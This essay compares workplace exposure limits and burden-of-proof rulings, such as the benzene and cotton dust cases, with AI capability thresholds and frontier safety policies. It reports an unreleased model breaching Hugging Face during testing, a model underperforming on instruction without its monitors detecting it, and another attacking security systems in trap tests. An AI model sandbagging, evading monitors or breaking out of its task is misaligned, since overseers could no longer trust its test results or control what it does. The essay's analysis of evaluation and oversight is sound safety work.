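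To keep the days above the limit to 5%, typical exposure has to be 1.645 standard deviations below it. With a GSD of 2, that means dividing the limit by 2^1.645, or about 3.1, so typical exposure can be only about a third of the limit.

A geometric standard deviation (GSD) of 2 is fairly high. In the NIOSH report *Exposure Measurement Action Level and Occupational Environmental Variability*, Leidel, Busch and Crouse (1975) compiled 105 GSDs for dusts, half of them above about 1.65, and 59 for gases and vapours, half above about 1.55. Many of the gas and vapour figures are rough because they came from only three samples. At a GSD of 1.6, a worker whose exposure on a typical day is half the limit would exceed the limit on about 7% of days.

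A few more samples don't settle whether the limit has been exceeded. When BOHS repeated the cotton-mill calculation with seven of the 26 results, the estimated average barely changed, but the worst days became much harder to estimate. With all 26 results, BOHS could be 95% certain that no more than one result in 20 would exceed 1.98 milligrams. With seven, that figure rose to 6.9 milligrams.

BOHS tests individual shifts because regulators define almost all workplace limits over eight hours or 15 minutes. It does so even for diseases that develop over years, where an occasional day of high exposure matters less.

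### OSHA's action level

In 1975 OSHA proposed rules under which an employer's duties would begin at an action level of half the legal limit. If a worker's exposure to the solvent 2-butanone was between the action level and the limit, the employer would have to measure it again at least every two months. If exposure was above the limit, the employer would have to measure it monthly, reduce it and tell the worker in writing within five days. The employer could stop measuring after two consecutive results below the action level, taken at least a week apart.

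Leidel and colleagues at NIOSH supplied the statistical argument. They wanted employers to be 95% confident that a worker's exposure exceeded the limit on no more than 5% of days, and they calculated how much one day's result could contribute to that confidence. Leidel, Busch and Lynch (1977) repeated the argument for employers in *Occupational Exposure Sampling Strategy Manual*, where they compared declaring a worker safe after one good result to accepting a factory's entire production after testing one product.

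The last column of the table gives NIOSH's results. The other figures follow from the lognormal distribution.

| GSD | Days above the limit if a typical day is at half of it | Highest typical day that keeps such days to 5% | Chance that at least 5% of days exceed the limit, after one reading at half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.4% | 0.65 of the limit | 17% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 0.51 of the limit | 47% |
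| 2 | 16% | 0.32 of the limit | 72% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.16 of the limit | 83% |

An action level of half the exposure limit is too high to meet NIOSH's own aim in most workplaces. It is low enough only where the geometric standard deviation (GSD) of exposures is below about 1.22, and Leidel and colleagues thought exposures varied that little in very few workplaces. At a GSD of 2, the action level would have to be 0.115 of the limit. Leidel and colleagues considered giving each worker a separate action level, but employers would have needed too many samples to measure each worker's variability, so the team settled on one fraction for everyone.

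The compromise is defensible because a result above the action level mainly leads to more measurement. A company can tolerate many false alarms if each one requires another air sample rather than a shutdown. OSHA still uses the same fraction for benzene, whose action level is 0.5 ppm. However, the calculation assumed that exposure varied around a stable level. Leidel and colleagues acknowledged that it did not account for changes that raise the level itself, such as closed windows in winter or failing ventilation.

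### The European tests

The European standard EN 689 gives employers a strategy for comparing workers' exposure with the limits, according to OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency. Under the 2018 version, an employer first groups workers who do similar jobs in similar ways. The employer can stop after three measurements if all of them are below 10% of the limit. With four measurements the cut-off is 15%, and with five it is 20%.

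These cut-offs seem extreme because they allow for how little three samples can reveal. If exposures had a GSD of 2 and exceeded the limit on 5% of days, about one in 10,000 sets of three random samples would fall entirely below a tenth of the limit. With a GSD of 3, about one in 30 would.

An employer whose results are too high for the short test but still below the limit has to take more samples to show, with 70% confidence, that fewer than 5% of exposures exceed the limit. BOHS recommends at least nine measurements for this. With nine results and a measured GSD of 2, the group passes only if its typical exposure is below about 24% of the limit. With 15 results the cutoff rises to 26%, and with perfect knowledge it would be 32%. Employers who measure more can therefore pass with slightly higher exposures.

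A sharp limit with no such procedure discourages further measurement. BOHS points out that an employer with a couple of results below the limit has a reason to stop measuring, since the next one might be above it.

The stricter procedure changes real decisions. *Is the New EN689 a Better Standard to Test Compliance* applied the old and new versions of the standard to the same dust measurements from 210 groups of workers at European minerals companies. 83% of groups passed the statistical test under the old version, and about 71% passed under the new one.

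### Errors in testing a model

AI test results vary too, because a model generates its answers partly at random. Suppose a model can build a working cyberattack in one attempt out of 20. Ten test runs would miss this ability 60% of the time, while an attacker who ran the model 100 times would almost certainly succeed. Too few runs therefore make a model look safer than it is. A single success can also make it look more dangerous than it is, if the user cannot recognise the good answer. A hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked, but a novice with 20 versions of a laboratory protocol may not know which to follow.

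Testers can reduce this error with more runs, as hygienists do with more samples. More runs don't help with weak elicitation, because every run repeats the same underestimate. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 addressed this by requiring tests on model versions without safety training. It also required testers to consider what a realistic attacker could add through fine-tuning, better tools and expert prompting.

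During a test in mid-2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities, according to its chief scientist, who is quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, which would also hide its abilities. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform in evaluations, could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI therefore can't rely on those monitors to catch a model that underperforms deliberately, though the result doesn't show that Astra would do so on its own.

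Tests of behaviour are also less reliable if a model can recognise them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built traps from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to it, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that had recognised the traps could have produced the same result.

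Improvements after testing also lead to underestimates, and Anthropic's policy conceded that their size was very difficult to estimate.

Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model writes attacks for known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra still did much better than Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

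A low score on a dangerous-capability test deserves more suspicion than a high one, because underestimates are harder to correct. Testers can correct an overestimate by writing new questions or, in biology, by running a practical trial. To correct an underestimate, they have to discover an ability that the model has not yet shown.

### Two decision rules

When the evidence is uncertain, the 1977 manual by Leidel and colleagues recommends opposite assumptions for employers and inspectors. An employer should assume exposure is too high until measurements show that it is not. A government inspector has to prove a violation, and should therefore assume the employer is complying until measurements show otherwise.

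If two four-hour samples together cover a shift and the method has typical accuracy, the employer needs an average below about 0.88 times the limit to show compliance for that day with 95% confidence. An inspector needs an average above about 1.12 times the limit to show a violation with the same confidence. Between those figures, neither compliance nor a violation can be proved. Requiring more certainty from inspectors leaves workers less protected. When the true exposure is 12% above the limit, an inspector who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly citing an employer exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of proving the violation. If the inspector accepts only a 1% risk, that chance falls to 27%.

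An AI developer follows the inspector's rule if it acts only when tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, and the employer's rule if it acts whenever it cannot rule out a crossing.

Under the inspector's rule, a developer that tests its models poorly finds nothing and has no further duties. The employer's rule gives the developer a reason to test well, if ruling out a crossing requires strong evidence. Hygienists specify 70% or 95% confidence, but neither Anthropic's 2025 policy nor OpenAI's announcements about Astra gave a figure.

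### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied the employer's rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, the stricter of the two sets it had specified at the time. It applied the rule to the lower of its two thresholds for weapons.

The preparations had begun with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic judged that it was far enough below the threshold for the baseline safeguards, but noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It then decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, whether or not tests showed a need. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor at some of these tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic still had not established that Opus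 4 had crossed the threshold. It noted that the closer a model is to the threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

The new safeguards included separate AI models, called classifiers, that read users' requests and Opus 4's answers and blocked certain information about biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because the weights are a large file, a thief would need longer to copy them, and staff would have more chance to notice.

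A rule of acting on doubt could push every model to the highest level of safeguards, because some doubt always remains. Anthropic avoided this by also testing Opus 4 against the next level, ASL-4, and concluding that the model didn't need it. The company kept the baseline safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model whose results did not come close to the threshold. It said it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

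A false alarm would have done fairly little harm. The classifiers needed moderately more computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. If Anthropic had waited for proof and the model had been over the threshold, people with bad intentions could have used it in the meantime with weaker safeguards.

### Astra, from warning to designation

OpenAI also acted while uncertain, at a higher level of capability, and gave up more to do so. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

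| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical capability | Tightened security, paused Astra work that fell short of the new requirements, and monitored all of the model's work as an agent |
| 18 August | Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical | Reported a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
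| 28 August | It had not yet announced a decision | Restarted a large training run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | Astra met the Critical threshold | Announced the designation and limits on access |
| 3 September | Its safeguards were sufficient for release | Released Astra |

If OpenAI had waited for proof, the measures of 7 August could have started 25 days later. During those weeks its own staff and systems were using the model, so the danger did not depend on a public release. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and the company might have paused some training after the incident even without the threshold.

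OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that Astra's safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

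OpenAI resolved its doubt in less than four weeks, but Anthropic released Opus 4 without resolving its own. The difference is largely due to the subject, because testers can watch a model carry out a cyberattack but have to infer much more about biological weapons. The "cannot rule out" stage may therefore be brief in cybersecurity but lasting in biology. If it does last, every leading model will need the stricter safeguards, and the threshold will no longer help developers distinguish between models.

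### An action level for AI

An AI equivalent of OSHA's action level would be a lower mark at which a developer had to test more thoroughly and start preparing safeguards. Anthropic's May 2025 policy set one for automated research, which was the ability to complete, without help, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic considered both of its automated-research thresholds safely out of reach for a model below that mark. Once a model reached it, the company would begin testing for the thresholds and publish an update on its progress. It also aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by then.

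Pistillo (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposes a general version of this idea in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*. Developers would break each dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can have that ability. Experts would order these skills from basic ones to those closest to catastrophe, and publish the list as a standard. Developers would commit in advance to particular safeguards when a model acquired particular skills. They would also pause if they could not make a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the model was safe enough for its intended use.

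If a skill is necessary for a dangerous capability, failing a test of that skill would be good evidence that a model is safe, as it was with the quick tests of biological knowledge. A model that passes may still be far from dangerous, just as a worker whose exposure is half the limit may never exceed it, so a pass should lead to more testing.

In cybersecurity, a model might first write attacks for known flaws, then find unknown ones, then combine several to take over a hardened system. OpenAI tested Astra on all of these. A high score on known flaws could serve as an action level, because it is easy to measure and falls well short of the Critical definition.

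It is hard to show that a skill is necessary, because a model may reach the same result by a route that nobody listed. A developer that relied on the list would then be falsely reassured. Pistillo acknowledges other objections: knowledge of AI capabilities is limited, new ones appear quickly, and experts may never agree on the list. He proposes starting with the parts they do agree on. That seems reasonable if passing the test for one precursor doesn't excuse a developer from other tests.

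Nobody knows how far below a threshold an AI action level should be. NIOSH had more than 160 measurements of variability when it justified setting its action level at half the exposure limit, and that figure was still a compromise. AI developers could start by recording when their models acquire each precursor and when they cross the threshold. At OpenAI, for example, about six months passed between February 2026, when the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and the point at which it could no longer rule out Critical.

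That interval is much shorter than the time it usually takes to agree on a standard. Pistillo notes that the International Organization for Standardization typically takes about three years. At that pace, a committee that started work when OpenAI released its first High model would finish in early 2029. Pistillo suggests that developers first agree on a list through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

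## How much risk is accepted, and who must prove it

For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, no exposure is known to be safe, and some scientists think a single molecule could start a tumour in a susceptible person. Nobody can check this directly, because a few extra cases would be undetectable among the cancers people get anyway. Toxicologists therefore usually assume that the risk is proportional to the dose, so only zero exposure carries no risk. On that assumption, anyone who sets a limit above zero accepts some deaths and has to decide how many.

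### The benzene decision

In the 1970s OSHA avoided this choice. Its policy was to presume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as the affected industries could manage. In February 1978 it applied the policy to benzene and cut the limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. When OSHA proposed the change, it asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

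The evidence linking benzene to leukaemia was strong at high exposures but weak at 10 ppm. In a Dow Chemical study, three of 594 workers had died of leukaemia, when 0.2 deaths were expected, and apparently none of the three had breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. Dow's researchers didn't consider this proof, because the three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and the study found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher benzene exposures. An industry witness calculated that current exposures would cause at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected this estimate but said it could not make a precise one of its own.

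Industry groups challenged the rule in court. According to *The Benzene Case*, a law review note, Justice John Paul Stevens told a lawyer at the hearing, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." In July 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four.

Stevens (1980) concluded in the main opinion of *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* that OSHA had to find that workers faced a "significant risk", which the standard could reduce, before issuing any standard. He reasoned that a safe workplace didn't have to be free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Under OSHA's policy, the agency could have imposed huge costs to control any of thousands of suspected carcinogens without showing that workers would benefit much.

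Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene might well be. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and he left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

He also put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk. He noted that some other laws required a rule's opponents to prove that a substance was safe, but this one did not. Stevens said that OSHA didn't have to wait for deaths or have anything close to scientific certainty, and that it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also set a limit of, say, 5 ppm, require monitoring and medical tests at lower exposures,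 and use the results to decide whether to lower the limit further.

Only two other justices joined the part about the burden of proof. A fourth, Lewis Powell, accepted the significant-risk requirement but thought OSHA had at least tried to meet it. William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the agency a choice that belonged to Congress. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a comment on the case, calls the opinion "lengthy and confusing".

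Thurgood Marshall, joined by three colleagues, dissented because he found no basis in the Act for the significant-risk requirement. OSHA had concluded that benzene was dangerous at these levels but that nobody could yet say how dangerous, and Marshall thought the Act let it regulate on that basis. If the agency had to measure the risk first, he argued, the burden of scientific uncertainty would fall on the workers Congress had passed the Act to protect.

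Marshall was right about who would bear that burden, but OSHA could probably have met Stevens's test. The industry's own witness estimated two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, which amounts to 15 over a 45-year working life, or 1 in 2,000. That is half the risk in Stevens's petrol example. The witness offered this figure as an upper bound, but Stevens allowed OSHA to err on the side of caution. In the petrochemical industry, only 7 of 496 exposed workers breathed more than 5 ppm, so a worker exposed at the 10 ppm limit for a whole career would have faced a higher risk than the average. OSHA later estimated the risk and reissued the 1 ppm limit in 1987. Researchers have attributed deaths to the delay.

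### Germany's two risk levels

German regulators publish the kind of number that Stevens declined to give. The Committee on Hazardous Substances, which includes employers, unions, government officials and scientists, has set two levels of cancer risk for all carcinogens without a known safe level. It considers a risk of up to 4 in 1,000 over a 40-year working life tolerable, and a risk of up to 4 in 10,000 acceptable. Its long-term aim is to lower the acceptable level to 4 in 100,000.

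Toxicologists then work out which concentration of each substance corresponds to each risk. For benzene, the tolerable concentration is 0.6 ppm and the acceptable concentration is 0.06 ppm. Workers should not breathe more than the tolerable concentration. Between the two concentrations, the employer has to keep reducing exposure, and the duties grow stricter as exposure approaches the tolerable concentration. Below the acceptable concentration, the employer has to do little more.

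These concentrations are extrapolated from workers who breathed much more, so they are less certain than they look. But the committee has separated the estimate of risk from the decision about how much risk to tolerate, which OSHA's policy combined. Toxicologists can therefore revise the benzene figures without reopening the argument over how many cancers are tolerable. The published risks can also be used to judge other countries' limits. If risk is proportional to dose, a career at the US limit of 1 ppm carries a risk of nearly 7 in 1,000 on the German figures, which is above the tolerable level. At 10 ppm, the limit that the Supreme Court left in place, the risk would be about 67 in 1,000.

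### From an accepted risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, an approach that also starts from an accepted risk. They describe a similar two-level arrangement that many industries use. Above the upper level, nobody may proceed, whatever it would cost to reduce the risk. Between the levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

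Some invented figures show how an accepted risk could become a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator accepts an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year that a model will enable a biological attack, and that a capable group makes a serious attempt once every ten years. The model may then raise a group's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, because 0.1 attempts a year times 0.001 is 1 in 10,000. A model that gives more help than that would cross the capability threshold.

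The main objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities. Even Hong and colleagues' trial with 153 novices was far too small to detect a change of 0.1 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues largely accept the objection. There have been few incidents to learn from, and expert judgement is unreliable about rare catastrophes. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad range instead of giving a clear line.

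A company also has a reason to produce a low risk estimate if its product launch depends on one. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different assessor, so that no single assessor estimates the total risk. That would make the total harder to manipulate, but each assessor would still have little data.

Older industries offer little guidance on what level of risk to accept, because their limits vary so widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The number of dangers a single limit covers also matters. US regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket-launch hazards, then replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A developer that accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of ten kinds of AI misuse would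 be accepting about 1 in 1,000 overall.

Koessler and colleagues still want developers to choose an accepted level of risk, as one consideration among several. They point out that developers already accept some risk whenever they release a model, and that choosing the level beforehand makes it harder to decide later that whatever risk was found is acceptable. They also think regulators have the best claim to choose the level.

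### What developers say they accept

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They also scored how well each company stated its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. Meta scored highest on this, at 22%. OpenAI scored 16%, xAI scored 13%, and most of the others scored under 10%.

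No framework combined a severity of harm with a probability. The table compares three of them with California's SB 53 and with rules from older fields.

| Rule or policy | Harm | Highest accepted probability |
|---|---|---|
| German rule on carcinogens | Cancer in one worker | 4 in 1,000 over a working life |
| British nuclear industry | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
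| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | None stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | None stated |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |
| Meta | Described outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams | None stated |

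SB 53 covers "foreseeable and material" risks but doesn't say how probable a risk must be to count as material. One developer could ignore a 1% chance of contributing to 60 deaths while another treated the same chance as intolerable, and both could defend their reading. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also differs from the companies' own definitions of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the law, uses SB 53's definition, but the company's *Preparedness Framework* sets the economic threshold for "severe harm" more than a hundred times as high.

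Stelling and colleagues found that almost no company had described how it chose its risk tolerance or sought outside advice on it. Google DeepMind says it has no explicit criteria for accepting risk from misaligned models, because its thresholds for them are still exploratory. None of the 12 companies had shown in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its stated tolerance.

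The scores warrant some caution because they measure what a company has written down, so a careful company with a short framework scores badly. The researchers also call their criteria aspirational. Rankings vary with the method: Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The finding that probabilities are missing doesn't depend on how the frameworks are scored, since anyone can look for them in the text.

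### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate for cyberattacks what the frameworks leave out. For each kind of attack they use the formula:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

For each kind of attack, they compare the harm with AI to the harm without it. They then add up the differences and adjust the total for how widely the developer makes the model available.

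Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. In 6 out of 10 runs it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which no model had done before 2026. They assume at first that anyone can use the model through a public interface.

One example is ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and cause $4 million of harm each, for a total of $100 billion. They also assume that the model leads to 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of these succeed, as in the simulation. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.

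| Kind of attack | Extra attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Unknown flaws used against hardened organisations | 125 | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
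| Six other kinds | – | – | – | $21.6 billion |
| Total | – | – | – | $67.9 billion |

The estimated harm depends heavily on who can access the model and how. If Anthropic published the model's weights, the added harm would double to about $136 billion. It would be $39 billion for a public service with safety filters, and about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers had access. Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with the $1 billion in SB 53. To get below that amount, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service gives them. Anterola and colleagues had no measurements of the effect of each type of access and chose the values themselves, so they present the 1.5% figure as a target for auditors to test.

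The comparison with SB 53 is loose because the law refers to a single incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from huge numbers of small crimes, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that AI does not help defenders. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the added harm from phishing, fraud and other common crime, the total would still be about $31 billion.

The estimate could also be too low, because the ransomware figure counts only the extra attempts. If existing attackers also used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, the same formula would give $32 billion of added ransomware harm instead of $12 billion. But when Anterola and colleagues multiplied the chances of success at each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4% instead of 60%, a sevenfold difference they leave unresolved.

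A more basic problem is that the total barely depends on the dangerous ability. It is $55.9 billion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack in two of ten runs, and $49.9 billion for a model that never completed it. All three figures are far above the $1 billion benchmark, so the benchmark can't be used to place a threshold between these models. Anterola and colleagues set their lowest proposed threshold at any completion of the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget, and they say this threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They therefore haven't derived a capability threshold from an accepted risk, which is what Koessler and colleagues recommended. Their calculation is more useful for comparing ways of releasing a model, and because every assumption is visible, researchers can replace the guesses as companies report incidents.

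### Why there is no number for biology

There is almost no data to put into the formula for biological weapons. There have been practically no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody has observed how often people attempt one, how often they succeed, or how many people they would kill. Researchers can use breach reports to correct a bad estimate of ransomware losses, but they have no comparable way to find out that an estimate for bioweapons is wrong.

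Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. If a group has a 50% chance of planning an attack well and a 1% chance of getting through all the practical stages, its overall chance is 0.5%. A model that made good planning certain would raise the overall chance only to 1%, but one that raised the practical part from 1% to 10% would raise it to 5%.

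Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and models already score close to the maximum on some of them. No single test measures the whole sequence, still distinguishes between the best models, and has support from more than one company. The simple product can also be misleading, because an attacker who fails by one route may have others. Automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design could make the practical stages easier too.

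Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole sequence. Experts using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the 2 that Anthropic had chosen as a warning sign. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. A model might also have detected the trial and given weaker answers as a result.

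Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the threshold they would set if they had the evidence. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would simulate many attempts across the range of their answers. A model would meet one version of the threshold if it doubled an attacker's chance of success in at least a tenth of the simulations, mainly by helping with the practical stages. This rule is cautious, but nobody has yet collected the estimates it needs. They were right to leave the number blank, because a guess might have become as hard to change as the beryllium limit, which lasted half a century.

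### The burden of proof

Without an agreed level of acceptable risk, the outcome depends heavily on who has the burden of proof, because that side loses when the evidence is too weak to prove either danger or safety. OSHA's policy required industry to prove that a carcinogen had a safe level, which may be impossible. Stevens required OSHA to prove a significant risk, which OSHA said it couldn't measure.

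An AI developer can take on the burden of proof by making a structured argument called a safety case. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for applying them to AI, on the grounds that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

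Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that an AI safety case might use: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first argument fails once a model succeeds at tests of that ability, and the developer then has to rely more on its safeguards and on evidence about how the model tends to behave. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks were especially weak on this last point, with a median score of 6% for measures to keep models from escaping control.

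If a regulator has to prove danger, developers can carry on as before when the evidence is poor. The developer holds most of the evidence and has little reason to look for more, since whatever it finds could be used against it. A "more likely than not" standard of proof is also badly suited to catastrophes. A regulator who saw a 30% chance that a model would give real help to bioweapon makers could not meet it, although few people would want the model released on those odds. SB 53 requires even less of developers, because California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for releasing a model that is too dangerous.

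If the developer has to prove safety, poor evidence may delay a harmless and useful model, perhaps indefinitely. Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was below its threshold for weapons, and a strict rule might have kept the model off the market. Reviewers may also start to accept weak arguments if nobody can meet the standard, and the safety case then becomes a formality. The developer chooses which evidence to present, so the reliability of a safety case depends on how well the reviewer checks it.

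So far, that person usually works for the developer. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's policy of April 2026 called for "a compelling argument" that a model did not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. The same month, the company wrote that many models already gave "significant help" if its threshold for novel weapons was read literally. It said this reading didn't match the risks it had in mind and that it would probably change the wording. It did so in May. The change may have been justified, since a threshold that many ordinary models cross is of little use. But Anthropic could decide for itself what "significant" meant, whereas OSHA had to defend its approach in court.

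A workable compromise would put the burden of proof on the developer without demanding certainty. A regulator would publish the risk it accepts, as the German committee does, and independent reviewers would decide whether the developer's evidence is good enough. If the evidence were ambiguous, the developer could release the model with stricter safeguards, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, but would have to keep collecting evidence. Stevens's suggestion of monitoring workers exposed below the limit had the same purpose. This would work less well for the most dangerous models, because nobody could count on the safeguards being strong enough.

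If Congress passes one of the three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but doesn't clearly say who bears the burden of proof, a court may have to decide, as Justice Stevens did in the benzene case.

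## What counts as feasible

The benzene decision required OSHA to show a significant risk before setting a limit, but did not decide whether the agency also had to show that reducing the risk was worth the cost. The Supreme Court answered that question a year later in a case about cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis in textile workers.

### The cotton dust decision

The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires OSHA to choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no worker suffers serious harm to health. Congress added the feasibility phrase after Senator Peter Dominick warned that the original text might let the agency shut down every business in the country.

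In 1978 OSHA limited cotton dust to 200 micrograms per cubic metre in yarn-making, with higher limits for some other work, and estimated that compliance would cost $656.5 million. Textile companies argued that the agency had to show a reasonable relation between the costs and the benefits. The new Reagan administration asked the Supreme Court to send the rule back so that OSHA could compare the two.

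In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to require a cost-benefit test. The majority took "feasible" to mean "capable of being done" and held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it told OSHA to adopt the most protective standard that industry could achieve. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA concluded that the ruling not only made such a test unnecessary but prohibited it.

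Cost still matters under this rule, because a limit that an industry can't afford isn't feasible. In a 1980 case about lead, a federal appeals court explained that a limit can be feasible even if some companies close, as long as the industry as a whole survives and stays competitive. OSHA can also require technology that only the most advanced plants have. But it can't relax a feasible limit just because the health benefit seems too small for the money.

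When OSHA sets a higher limit because a lower one isn't feasible, it has to explain the decision and estimate the remaining risk. In 2006 it set the limit for hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer, at 5 micrograms per cubic metre after concluding that a lower limit wasn't feasible across the affected industries. It estimated that exposure at that level over a working lifetime would cause 10 to 45 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers. That is a poor result for the workers, but the estimate lets them and their unions see how much risk they are being asked to bear, and they can challenge the claim that nothing better is possible.

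The ACGIH presented its early TLVs as health-based, although they tracked the exposures that industry was already achieving. Someone who thought a TLV was too high therefore had to argue about toxicology, even if the real reason for the number was the cost of ventilation.

### Separate committees in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, a committee of scientists at the Health Council, which advises the government, reviews the evidence and publishes a value based only on health. A committee of the Social and Economic Council, where employers and unions are represented, then considers whether companies can meet it. The government sets the legal limit after hearing from both.

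For carcinogens with no known safe level, the scientists calculate two concentrations. One corresponds to 4 extra cancers per 1,000 workers over a 40-year working life, which is normally the highest risk the system allows, and the other to 4 per 100,000, which is the target. The second committee looks for the lowest feasible limit between the two.

A legal limit can end up far above the scientists' values, as it did for diesel exhaust. In 2019 the Health Council calculated that the highest risk normally allowed corresponded to 1.03 micrograms of soot carbon per cubic metre of air, and the target risk to 0.011 micrograms, far less than city air contains. The legal limit that took effect in 2020 is 10 micrograms, almost ten times the first of those values.

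The separation held, in that the scientists didn't raise their figure to a level a garage or building site could achieve, but it did not make the legal limit health-based. Its main benefit is that anyone can compare the scientists' figure with the legal limit and ask the government to justify the difference.

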